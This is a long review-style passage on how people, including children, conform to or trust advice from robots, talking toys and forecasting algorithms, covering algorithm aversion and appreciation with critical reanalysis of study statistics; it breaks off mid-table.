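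People preferred a human's reading of Dixit drawings, although toy robots had swayed players in a game with the same kind of drawings. Riva and colleagues note that participants in the 2021 follow-up thought the robots were as good at the game as they were, and had no human adviser to compare them with. People may follow a machine that seems good enough when no adviser who seems better is available.

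Expectations about competence can also weaken with experience. In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021), people made perceptual estimates and could revise them after seeing a partner's. They shifted their estimates more towards those of a humanoid robot than towards those of a human or a computer, but the difference shrank as they saw more of the partner's answers.

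### A quiz with a voice assistant

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems, summarizes earlier research as showing that normative conformity to machines is generally weak, but stronger when a robot looks or behaves more like a person. This suggests that competence isn't all that matters, unless people take a robot's humanlike manner as a sign of competence.

Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, varied only how an assistant communicated. They gave 163 people an online quiz with 20 general knowledge questions, such as which city has the largest population. After each answer, a supposedly intelligent but actually scripted assistant offered a hint, and the participant could answer again. The assistant never confirmed an answer. It gave facts, often irrelevant ones, or said it thought the answer was wrong. One group read the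 hints, another heard them in a synthetic voice, and the third heard them from an actor who sometimes added an "oh" or "uhm".

Participants changed 19 percent of their answers when the assistant used text, 23 percent when it used the synthetic voice and 30 percent when it used the human voice. Only the difference between the human voice and text was statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two voices was inconclusive (p = .20), so the experiment does not show that they differ, although Schreuter and colleagues infer that they do because only the human voice differed significantly from text. The human voice may have made people trust the assistant more or feel more connected to it, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations from the simpler one that people pay more attention to hints they hear.

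The percentages also exaggerate the assistant's influence. The researchers counted any changed answer as conformity, even when the change was not towards the hint's suggestion, and nobody took the quiz without hints, so it is unclear how many answers people would have changed anyway. The quiz is better evidence that the form of advice matters than of how often people follow it. People who said they had technical knowledge of AI changed fewer answers, perhaps because they expected less of the assistant.

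### After the machine gets it wrong

People can change their minds about a machine's competence within minutes. In Salomons and colleagues' card game, players who switched to the robots' card switched again in 55 percent of the next critical rounds if the card had turned out to be correct, but in only 29 percent if it had turned out to be wrong. Of the players who had switched to a wrong card, 56 percent never followed the robots again. One wrote that they had at first expected robots to be good at the task but later "completely disregarded" their answers.

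These figures are rough because they come from at most 26 switches. The 29 percent is also about the same as the rate among players who had kept their own card in the previous critical round (25 or 26 percent). A mistake may therefore have made people inclined to follow the robots about as likely to switch as other players, rather than unusually resistant. The fixed order of the rounds is also a problem, because nobody switched when the word was "control". Everyone who had followed the robots in the critical round before it therefore stopped, whatever they had just learned about the robots' ability.

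The Georgia researchers found a similar drop with many more people. In their third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this advice less weight than accurate advice, by about 0.11 when it supposedly came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it supposedly came from the algorithm. This difference is small, but it is consistent with research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err.

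The New Zealand robots gave many plainly wrong answers, which may also explain why they failed to sway people even on the ambiguous lines. If people yield to a machine mainly because they doubt their own answer and believe the machine is competent, a run of obvious errors should stop them from yielding. People can still yield to a human group after such errors, because they may want to avoid standing out even when they know the group is wrong.

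## Children's conformity to robots and talking toys

Vollmer and colleagues found that adults rarely copied small robots' wrong answers. They then repeated the line task with children, who had been more open to social influence in earlier research. The children copied the robots more often than the adults had, but much less often than press reports suggested.

### The line task at a primary school

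The 43 children were aged seven to nine and attended a primary school in the Plymouth area. Vollmer and colleagues randomly assigned 21 of them to do the task alone and 22 to do it with three Nao robots. The children did the task in a spare classroom over a single school day, and the experimenter called it an "eye test". The procedure was otherwise much the same as for the adults.

According to the University of Plymouth, children scored 87 percent alone and 75 percent with the robots. These figures must refer to the critical trials, because they match the counts derived from the paper's statistics for those trials. Children alone gave 34 wrong answers out of 252, and children with robots gave 65 out of 264 (P = .002). On the neutral trials, where the robots answered correctly, children with robots did slightly better than children alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

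Of the 65 wrong answers, 48 (74 percent) matched the line the robots had named. Several news reports misunderstood this figure. Digital Trends' *Robots can peer pressure kids* reported that 74 percent of the children gave the robots' wrong answer, and Gizmodo's *Robot Peer Pressure Is the Newest Tech Threat to Children* said that children gave identical wrong answers "nearly 75 percent of the time". The children named the robots' line in 48 of 264 critical answers (18 percent), or about two of 12 per child on average, and some of those answers would have been wrong anyway.

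Vollmer and colleagues reject the possibility that the robots simply distracted the children, because accuracy did not fall on the neutral trials. But a distracted child could have answered those trials correctly by copying the robots. The fact that 74 percent of the children's errors matched the robots' answer is better evidence of conformity, since distraction alone would probably have divided the errors more evenly between the two wrong lines.

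The P value makes the result look more certain than it is. The standard error matches what you get by treating all 516 critical answers as independent, but they came from only 43 children, some of whom are probably more prone to error or conformity than others. If each child's answers had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the P value would rise from .002 to about .03. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about .08.

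### Comparing the children with the adults

By the same calculation, adults made 2 errors in 240 critical answers when alone, 6 with robots and 35 with human confederates. The paper's positive coefficient for adults with robots (0.26) is easy to misread because it compares them with the average of the three groups, not with people working alone. Adults with robots made slightly more errors than those working alone, but with so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

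The robots raised the children's error rate by 11 percentage points and the adults' by less than 2. Human confederates raised the adults' rate by 14 points, so robots influenced children almost as much as people influenced adults.

The task was harder for the children, who got 13 percent of the critical trials wrong when alone, compared with about 1 percent for the adults. Vollmer and colleagues treat the children's conformity as normative, but the right answer was evidently not always clear to the children, so some of the robots' influence may have been informational. Researchers could separate the effect of age from that of uncertainty by giving adults lines that they misjudge 13 percent of the time when alone.

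Vollmer's colleague Tony Belpaeme suggested a social explanation for the conformity, telling Digital Trends that children of this age suspend disbelief and see a robot as a social character. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer also suggested that the robots' size might make children see them as on their own level, but she said the cause was still unknown.

### Peer pressure or an adult's authority

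The experiment did not test children with other children as confederates, so it cannot show whether children yield to robots as they do to their peers. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, explaining that all but one of the children in each group would have had to act convincingly as fellow participants. Other researchers have avoided this problem by using optical devices that show one child a different image from the others without the child realising.

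Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, tested four-year-olds in 24 groups of four. Children often went along with three peers who had just given the same obviously wrong answer. A follow-up with 18 more groups found that the children had not changed their "real" judgment, so this was compliance rather than conversion. Nobody asked the Plymouth children again in private, so it is unclear whether they believed the robots.

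The experimenter, an adult running a test at the children's school, may also have given the robots authority by being there in that role and treating them as individuals. Vollmer and colleagues reply that the robots would still be exerting peer pressure. They add that robots usually belong to a person or organisation and so might pass on social pressure from their owners.

The point about owners is a good reason to care about the result, whatever its cause, but it does not support the claim about peer pressure. A child who agrees with a robot to please the teacher-like adult who brought it is not treating the robot as a peer. An experimenter could test this by leaving the room, or by telling the children beforehand that the robots often make mistakes.

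### A talking doll and moral judgments

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) went beyond line lengths to test whether a toy could change children's judgments of right and wrong, and whether it could get them to break a rule. They used My Friend Cayla, a commercial talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler. The researchers controlled its speech from a phone, so the study tested the influence of a talking toy, not an AI system.

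Forty children aged four to ten watched five short videos on a tablet and judged whether the action in each was "OK" or "not OK". Two actions were moral transgressions, teasing and hitting another child. The other three broke social conventions: taking out a toy during snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare. Twelve of the children then played tic-tac-toe with the doll and 14 played with an adult. Before these children judged each action again, their partner said it was OK. The partner did not argue if the child disagreed. The remaining 14 children judged the actions twice without a partner.

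Williams and colleagues counted children's changes from "not OK" to "OK". Children with the doll made more of these changes than the control group (p = .048), and children with the adult differed from the control group more clearly (p = .004). The doll's effect was statistically significant only on the moral questions (p = .033, versus p = .142 on the conventional ones), and the adult's only on the conventional questions.

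The data do not support the researchers' conclusion that the doll influenced moral judgments but not judgments about conventions. Finding one significant result and one nonsignificant result does not show that the two differ, especially with only 12 children and several tests. The reported medians even suggest the opposite, since the typical child with the doll seems to have changed one in three conventional answers and no moral ones.

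It is also unclear whether the children who changed a moral answer had changed their minds. Williams and colleagues suggest that some were testing the doll. One child stared at Cayla after it approved of teasing, answered "not OK", and then chose "OK" for the next three questions.

The doll had no visible effect on behaviour. In a second task, a researcher gave each of 31 children a box with a treat in it, asked them not to look inside, and left for up to five minutes. Some children waited alone. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the others to look. Six of the 12 children with the adult opened the box, as did two of the other 19. The eight children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as those who were alone. One of the eight moved the box out of the doll's reach and told the doll that it was "being very naughty".

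This result fits the idea that a machine's influence on children depends partly on whether adults appear to support it. In Plymouth, the experimenter had introduced the robots as participants in the test, while Cayla urged children to disobey the researcher. But the doll also looked and sounded like a toddler, and the researchers think some children saw it as a younger child who needed to learn the rules. A doll with an adult's voice might have persuaded more children.

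*How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, a review of research on AI and moral behaviour, reports that AI acting as a moral role model affects children's moral development more than adults'. The doll study can't confirm this, because it included no adults and measured judgments only minutes after the doll spoke.

### Whom children believe when they don't know the answer

Psychologists have done many more experiments on selective trust, the tendency to rely on some sources of information and not others. Typically, a child watches a robot or a person name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly. The same informant then gives a made-up name for an unfamiliar object, and the researchers record whether the child accepts it. Because the child has no name of their own for the object, these experiments test whether children learn from machines rather than whether they give up their own answers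 to agree with them.

Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, found that three-year-olds trusted a robot that had been accurate over one that had been inaccurate. This preference was stronger among children who thought the robots had minds.

However, young children seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a robot's. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. The children trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate people. When the informant had been wrong, the younger children trusted the robot less than the person, while the older ones treated the two alike.

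A similar change with age appears when an accurate robot contradicts an inaccurate person. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Canadian three-year-olds accepted names from the robot and the person equally often, while five-year-olds learned more from the robot. Huang (2023) explains in *Preschoolers and competent robot* that the results were similar with a truck-shaped robot, so a humanlike body was not necessary. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) also found that, when the informants did not speak, five-year-olds followed the accurate robot, but three-year-olds hesitated to prefer it to an inaccurate person.

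Children cannot use accuracy to choose between two informants with perfect records. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person who gave different names for the same objects. Children favoured whichever had been reliable earlier, and if both had been, they leaned towards the robot. But Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that this preference was stronger in younger children, and that older ones increasingly chose the human. Trust in robots therefore does not simply rise or fall with age. Older preschoolers seem better at following accuracy, but the studies disagree about which source children prefer when both have been equally accurate. The novelty of a robot on video may also have attracted the youngest.

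In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tracked how trust changed during a game. The 168 children, aged four to seven, each played with a partner on video, either a Nao robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an object, the child chose a name, and the screen showed which was correct. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

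In the first round, 62 percent of children with the robot and 61 percent of those with the woman accepted the suggestion, well above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Most still followed their partner after one error. After two errors, acceptance fell to 25–43 percent in most conditions, about the level of guessing. It fell to 7 percent when the woman said she had misled the child on purpose.

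Older children were less trusting throughout, and less trusting than the 168 adults who played the same game. They trusted a robot that apologised for its errors more than a woman who apologised for hers, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis and the size of the difference is very uncertain.

These findings complicate the idea that children are simply more gullible than adults with robots. Flanagan and colleagues' participants saw on the screen that their partner was wrong. This feedback is an important difference from the Plymouth experiment, where children could only compare the three robots' answers with what they saw themselves.

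### Voice assistants and chatbots

In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) extended the selective trust procedure to voice assistants. They assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about four on average, to a voice assistant, a robot or a person that was either accurate or inaccurate. Children trusted a voice assistant or robot only if it had been accurate, but they generally trusted a person even after errors.

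Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from what children say about them. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98 percent of the time and a grownup over a chatbot 60 percent of the time. Such preferences may not predict what children do with an answer. In the doll study, one child said that Cayla always told the truth, but had rejected all its judgments and often scolded it.

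Some evidence suggests that young users accept chatbots' mistakes. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which learners often missed a chatbot's errors but adopted fewer wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. The paper also notes that researchers usually measure children's trust with surveys or yes-or-no ratings, which reveal little about their reasoning.

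No known experiment has had children judge a moral question, hear a chatbot disagree, and then answer again in private. The doll study is the closest, but Cayla never defended its opinion when a child objected. A chatbot can answer objections and keep giving reasons, so it could influence children's moral judgments quite differently.

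## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The children in Flanagan and colleagues' naming game soon stopped following a partner who kept choosing the wrong name, whether the partner was a robot or a woman. Forecasting researchers have asked a similar question about adults, whether a mistake reduces their trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. Their experiments gave rise to the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation", which sound like opposites.

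Algorithm aversion means relying less on a machine's judgment than on human judgment that is no better. In the experiments that made the term popular, people watched a statistical model make forecasts and then bet on either the model or a person. Algorithm appreciation means that people give the same advice more weight if they think an algorithm produced it. The evidence for it comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which participants knew nothing about the adviser's record and could move as far towards the advice as they liked.

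Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are therefore not opposite ends of one scale. An all-or-nothing bet made after seeing errors measures something different from a partial revision made before seeing any. The algorithm is also compared with different human alternatives, often the participant's own judgment in the bet and another person's advice in the revision.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

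The American psychologist Paul Meehl made people's reluctance to use formulas a scientific puzzle. His 1954 book compared clinical prediction, where an expert judges each case in their head, with statistical prediction, where a formula combines the facts by a fixed rule. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion* that Meehl reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas did better than experts. A later analysis of 136 studies on health and behaviour found that formulas outperformed experts by 10 percent on average.

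Many clinicians refused to believe Meehl. Half a century later, a survey of 183 clinical psychologists found that only 31 percent used algorithms to make predictions. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that for decades the evidence that people distrust formulas was mostly anecdotes about experts like these. Experts who hear that a formula can do their job have reasons to resist it that other people lack.

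### Betting on a model after watching it work

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how successful each had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model based on past students' data also predicted the applicants' success.

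The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both the model's forecasts and their own. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. This single choice covered ten more applicants, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned one dollar.

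The model's paid forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it. Judging from the reported test statistic, the share betting on the model was about 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both sets of forecasts than among those who had never seen the model's.

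In the largest experiment, 1,036 people online ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. Some practised on ten states first and others did not, and then all of them bet on a single forecast. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average and the participants by 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online tutorial that reanalyses the original data, gives the number who bet on the model in each group. The table shows these numbers alongside the paper's average confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

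| What participants saw before betting | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Seeing the model's results reduced the share of people who bet on it from 57 to 43 percent. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to about one person in seven, and many people still chose the model after seeing it make mistakes.

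Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts had good evidence that the model was better. Across the five experiments, it beat 610 of these 741 people during practice. Even those it had beaten bet on it less often than people who had never seen it make forecasts, although in the smaller of the two airline experiments this difference could have been due to chance (p = .11).

### Whether errors cost a machine more trust

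Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. Their main evidence is the confidence ratings from four experiments that compared people who had and had not seen the forecasts. Seeing the algorithm's results lowered confidence in the algorithm in all four experiments, but seeing the human's results significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger errors.

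A possible objection is that expectations of the model fell more only because they started higher. In the large airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, and expected to get 17 right themselves. In fact, the model got about 6 right and people got about 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, while those who had seen their own results expected to get 8. Both expectations were lower by about half. On this measure, people were no harsher on the model than on themselves.

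After watching the model, participants still expected it to get more states right than they would and to make smaller errors on average, but most of them bet on themselves. Disappointment alone therefore cannot explain the bets. Across the five experiments, people who were equally confident in the model and the human also tended to choose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results.

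One explanation is that participants thought models were better at weighing information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect to correct their own errors but expect the model to repeat its errors. Abandoning the model would be sensible if the belief were correct and the person had time to improve. But participants in these experiments got no more feedback after placing their bets, so they had little opportunity to learn.

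Attachment to one's own judgment probably contributed too. To remove that factor, the researchers had 354 people choose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. People who had seen both sets of forecasts still bet on the model less often than those who had not seen the model's. The test statistic implies a gap of somewhat over 20 percentage points. This is the paper's best evidence that people hold errors against machines in particular.

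Even here, the difference in confidence was modest. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by 0.44 points, and seeing the other person's results lowered confidence in that person by 0.32. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than those in the first experiment had been to bet on it over themselves.

### A small amount of control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal issue 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a maths test. They told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose the model, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

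As long as people could adjust a model's forecasts, the size of the adjustment allowed hardly affected whether they chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they could not adjust. That rose to 71 percent when they could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68 percent when the limit was 2, which is far too little to correct a typical error. Participants with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, because more of them relied on it.

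More freedom to change the model's forecasts can reduce this benefit. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also report an airline experiment with 1,040 people. Of those who could not alter the forecasts, 47 percent chose the model, compared with 75 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 5 ranks. Another group could completely overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, and 77 percent of them chose the model. However, the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who could not alter the model's forecasts, partly because some participants moved far from the model's answers.

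None of these participants had seen the model make mistakes before choosing, so the results show that control makes a known imperfection easier to accept. Another experiment came closer to testing whether control preserves trust after people have used a model. Participants used the model for ten forecasts, with or without being able to adjust it, and then learned how well they had done. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied, more likely to think it superior to their own judgment and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round.

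In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. Some of the reluctance in these bets may therefore be reluctance to hand a decision over to anyone, human or machine.

The maths experiment also shows how much the measured attitude depends on the procedure. One group did not have to choose between the model and themselves. They saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it as they liked. Their final forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. If these participants would otherwise have been equally far away, the model moved them about 56 percent of the distance:

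1 − 8.2/18.7 ≈ 0.56

This is only roughly comparable to a weight of advice, because participants saw the model's number before forming their own view. Still, only a third of people would rely entirely on the model, while those who could combine its forecasts with their own judgment gave it more than half the weight.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues used the judge-advisor design to test whether people distrust algorithms before seeing how they perform. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and could then revise their estimate. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses.

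Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 and 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). Older participants in the photograph experiment relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones.

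The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the dating result wrongly expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

In those three experiments, the human advice came from a group. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm than to a single other person, with weights of 0.50 and 0.35 on the photograph task. Of the 52 participants who could choose their adviser instead, 39 chose the algorithm. The Georgia experiments on counting crowds also found that participants gave more weight to the algorithm when each had only one source of advice, though the difference was smaller.

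People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen earlier participant or from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 participants. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The best weight is 0.5 for advice from one equally accurate person, but close to 1 for an average of 314 estimates, which is much more accurate than a single guess. Participants fell short of these weights by about 0.26 with the person and 0.66 with the algorithm. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight than a stranger's, as in algorithm appreciation, but less than their own less accurate guesses, as in algorithm aversion.

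Logg and colleagues also tested how much people's reliance on a model depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment. They borrowed the airline task but gave participants no information about past performance. 88 percent bet on the model over another participant's forecast, while 66 percent bet on it over their own. Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant.

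Experiments using the same task gave people different information about the model before they chose between its forecasts and their own. With no information about its performance, 66 percent chose the model in Logg and colleagues' experiment and 54 percent in the original. The share was 47 percent when people knew the model's average error but could not adjust its forecasts, and 42 to 44 percent after they had watched it work. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in payment and in the number of forecasts at stake. But it suggests that learning a model's average error may put some people off, even if they never see a particular mistake.

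Logg and colleagues compared 70 experts who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups judged the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, such as the United Kingdom formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public relied more on the algorithm's advice than on the human advice, while the experts relied little on either. When the advice was labelled as algorithmic, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

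The professionals also discounted advice from people, so this result does not show that they were averse to algorithms. Given Dietvorst and colleagues' bet, they might well have chosen their own forecasts over the model's and appeared to distrust machines. The finding about accuracy is also tentative. It rests on three events, and the advice on one was badly wrong. That advice gave a 12 percent probability that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and the government imposed them two days before the deadline.

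### One forecaster who shows both effects

Suppose the manager of a bakery expects to sell 200 loaves on Friday. A new forecasting program predicts 300, and she raises her estimate to 245. She has moved 45 of the 100 loaves toward the program's forecast, so she has given it a weight of 0.45. If her human assistant had suggested 300, she would have raised her estimate only to 230, a weight of 0.3. Giving the same number more weight because it comes from a program is called algorithm appreciation.

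Over the next month, she records the program's forecasts beside her own unaided ones. The program's forecasts are off by 40 loaves on average and hers by 60, but on one busy Saturday the program's is off by 90. The owner offers her a bonus for accurate forecasts and asks whether to base it entirely on the program's forecasts or entirely on her own. She remembers that Saturday and chooses her own. She now shows algorithm aversion, because she has rejected the better forecaster after seeing it make a mistake.

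Her behaviour need not reflect a general change in her attitude to machines. At first she was implicitly comparing the program with her assistant, and later she compared it with herself. She had also learned that it makes mistakes, and the owner did not let her combine the two forecasts. If he had let her adjust the program's figures by a few loaves, she might have chosen it.

She could show both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation on the same day. After the bad Saturday, she might still give the program's advice a weight of 0.35, more than the 0.3 she gives her assistant's, while refusing to let the program determine her bonus. This is plausible because, after bad advice, participants in the Georgia experiments reduced the weight they gave the algorithm only slightly more than the weight they gave the crowd.

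### Whether people distrust algorithms by default

Later papers have often cited the 2015 experiments as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms. Logg and colleagues object that the experiments do not support this, because participants who had seen no results chose the model about as often as the human, or more often. Dietvorst and colleagues agree, writing in their 2016 paper that most participants chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, and that people are not always averse to relying on one.

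The disagreement is partly about definitions. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) define algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. They also recognise "softer" forms, where people prefer humans without clear evidence about which is better. A patient who wants a doctor rather than a program, without having seen either one's record, would show only a softer form. If researchers include such cases, aversion will look more common, but some of it may be reasonable caution about an unfamiliar source.

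Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, tested an even weaker hypothesis of aversion, that some participants would not choose the algorithm. Their experiment is more useful as a replication of the finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over it. They asked 157 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, to forecast share prices, and told them that a forecasting program had done reasonably well in seven out of ten past cases. Of those who could not influence the program, 44 percent chose it, compared with 69 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to five euros.

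A third group could instead decide how much weight the program gave to market sentiment, one of the four factors it used, and 58 percent of them chose the program. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that changing a program's output reduces aversion more effectively than influencing its input. The groups are too small to establish this, since a direct comparison of the two (36 of 52 and 31 of 53) gives a P value of about .25.

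Recent evidence also suggests that people may not dislike algorithms as such. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes people who avoid algorithms because they think them less able from people who dislike choosing them. In a preregistered online experiment, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether each came from a human or an algorithm. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This result does not contradict the bets, because evaluating an answer is easier than staking money on a source.

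Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025) note in *Not So Averse After All* that practitioners often avoid using algorithms for managerial forecasts, but that earlier studies give mixed evidence of aversion and suggest very different reasons for it. One possible reason is that people are attached to their own forecasts, which would fit the difference between 88 and 66 percent in Logg and colleagues' airline experiment.

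Dietvorst has since proposed a different explanation with Soaham Bharti. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, their research suggests that people accept human forecasts, though less predictable, because they want a chance of an exceptionally accurate one. This may explain some choices in very uncertain situations, but it does not easily explain the 2015 results. Participants in the airline experiments thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, and many still bet on their own forecasts.

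Dietvorst and colleagues' central finding still holds despite these criticisms. People who watch a model make mistakes become less willing to rely on it exclusively, even when it is better than the alternative and even when the alternative is a stranger. Logg and colleagues' finding is compatible with this because their participants had no record of the algorithm's performance and compared it with people like themselves, not with recognised experts.

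It is unclear how much of people's reluctance to follow algorithms after seeing them err is specific to machines, and how much comes from inflated expectations and attachment to their own judgment. An experiment could test this by giving participants equal expectations of a model and a human stranger, showing them identical errors from both, and then measuring how much weight they give each one's advice. If participants still discounted the model's advice more, neither inflated expectations nor attachment to their own judgment could explain the difference.

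## Why some tasks favour machine advice and others human advice

Most experiments on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation used estimates and forecasts, which can be judged right or wrong. People also want advice about illnesses, relationships and moral dilemmas, and may prefer a different source for it. Riva and colleagues' participants tended to favour an AI when counting dots and a human when interpreting drawings. Researchers first tried to explain such differences with a single distinction between kinds of task. More recently they have turned to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

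### Objective tasks and unique patients

An early proposal was that people trust algorithms with facts but not with matters of taste or feeling. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann tested this idea in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), using four online lab studies with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000. People trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Boston University's summary of the paper defines objective tasks, such as financial advice, as those involving measurable facts, and subjective tasks, such as dating advice, as those open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition.

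How people perceive a task seems to matter as much as the task itself. When Castelo and colleagues made a task seem more objective, people became more willing to use an algorithm for it. The researchers explain that consumers think of machines as logical but lacking emotion and intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where humans rely on feeling.

Logg and colleagues' dating experiment is compatible with this, even though participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than other people's. They were predicting how much somebody else would enjoy a date, which has a checkable answer, rather than choosing whom to date themselves.

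Medical diagnosis is harder to fit into the distinction. Whether a patient has a disease is a factual question, yet Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that an AI will overlook what is unusual about the patient. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human professional's decision.

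People in these experiments preferred the human provider when both had equally good records, but they clearly preferred the AI when its record was better. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, a reply to critics, Longoni and colleagues (2020) said they had meant only that people resist medical AI if all else is equal. Patients weigh that reluctance against other considerations, such as cost and performance.

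### Capability and personalization

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, proposed a more general rule, the capability-personalization framework. Under this framework, people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

The researchers call any preference for humans "AI aversion", which is broader than algorithm aversion as Dietvorst and colleagues studied it. Under this definition, a person who sensibly chooses a human because the machine is worse at the task would count as averse to AI.

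Qin, Lu and colleagues tested the framework by pooling 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated 93 situations, such as cancer diagnosis, on how capable AI seemed and how necessary personal treatment seemed.

The studies used many different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference relative to how much people's answers vary:

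d = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the typical spread of the answers. If people rate advisers from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 20 points, a d of 0.25 means that the AI's average rating is 5 points higher than the human's, and a d of −0.5 means that it is 10 points lower.

When AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans, and more strongly (d = −0.50). If the ratings follow a bell curve, even the larger effect means that a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI only about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no preference.

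The table shows the further breakdown of results from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, without eight extreme values. The last column gives the range in which about 80 percent of new results should fall.

| How the task seems | Number of results | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
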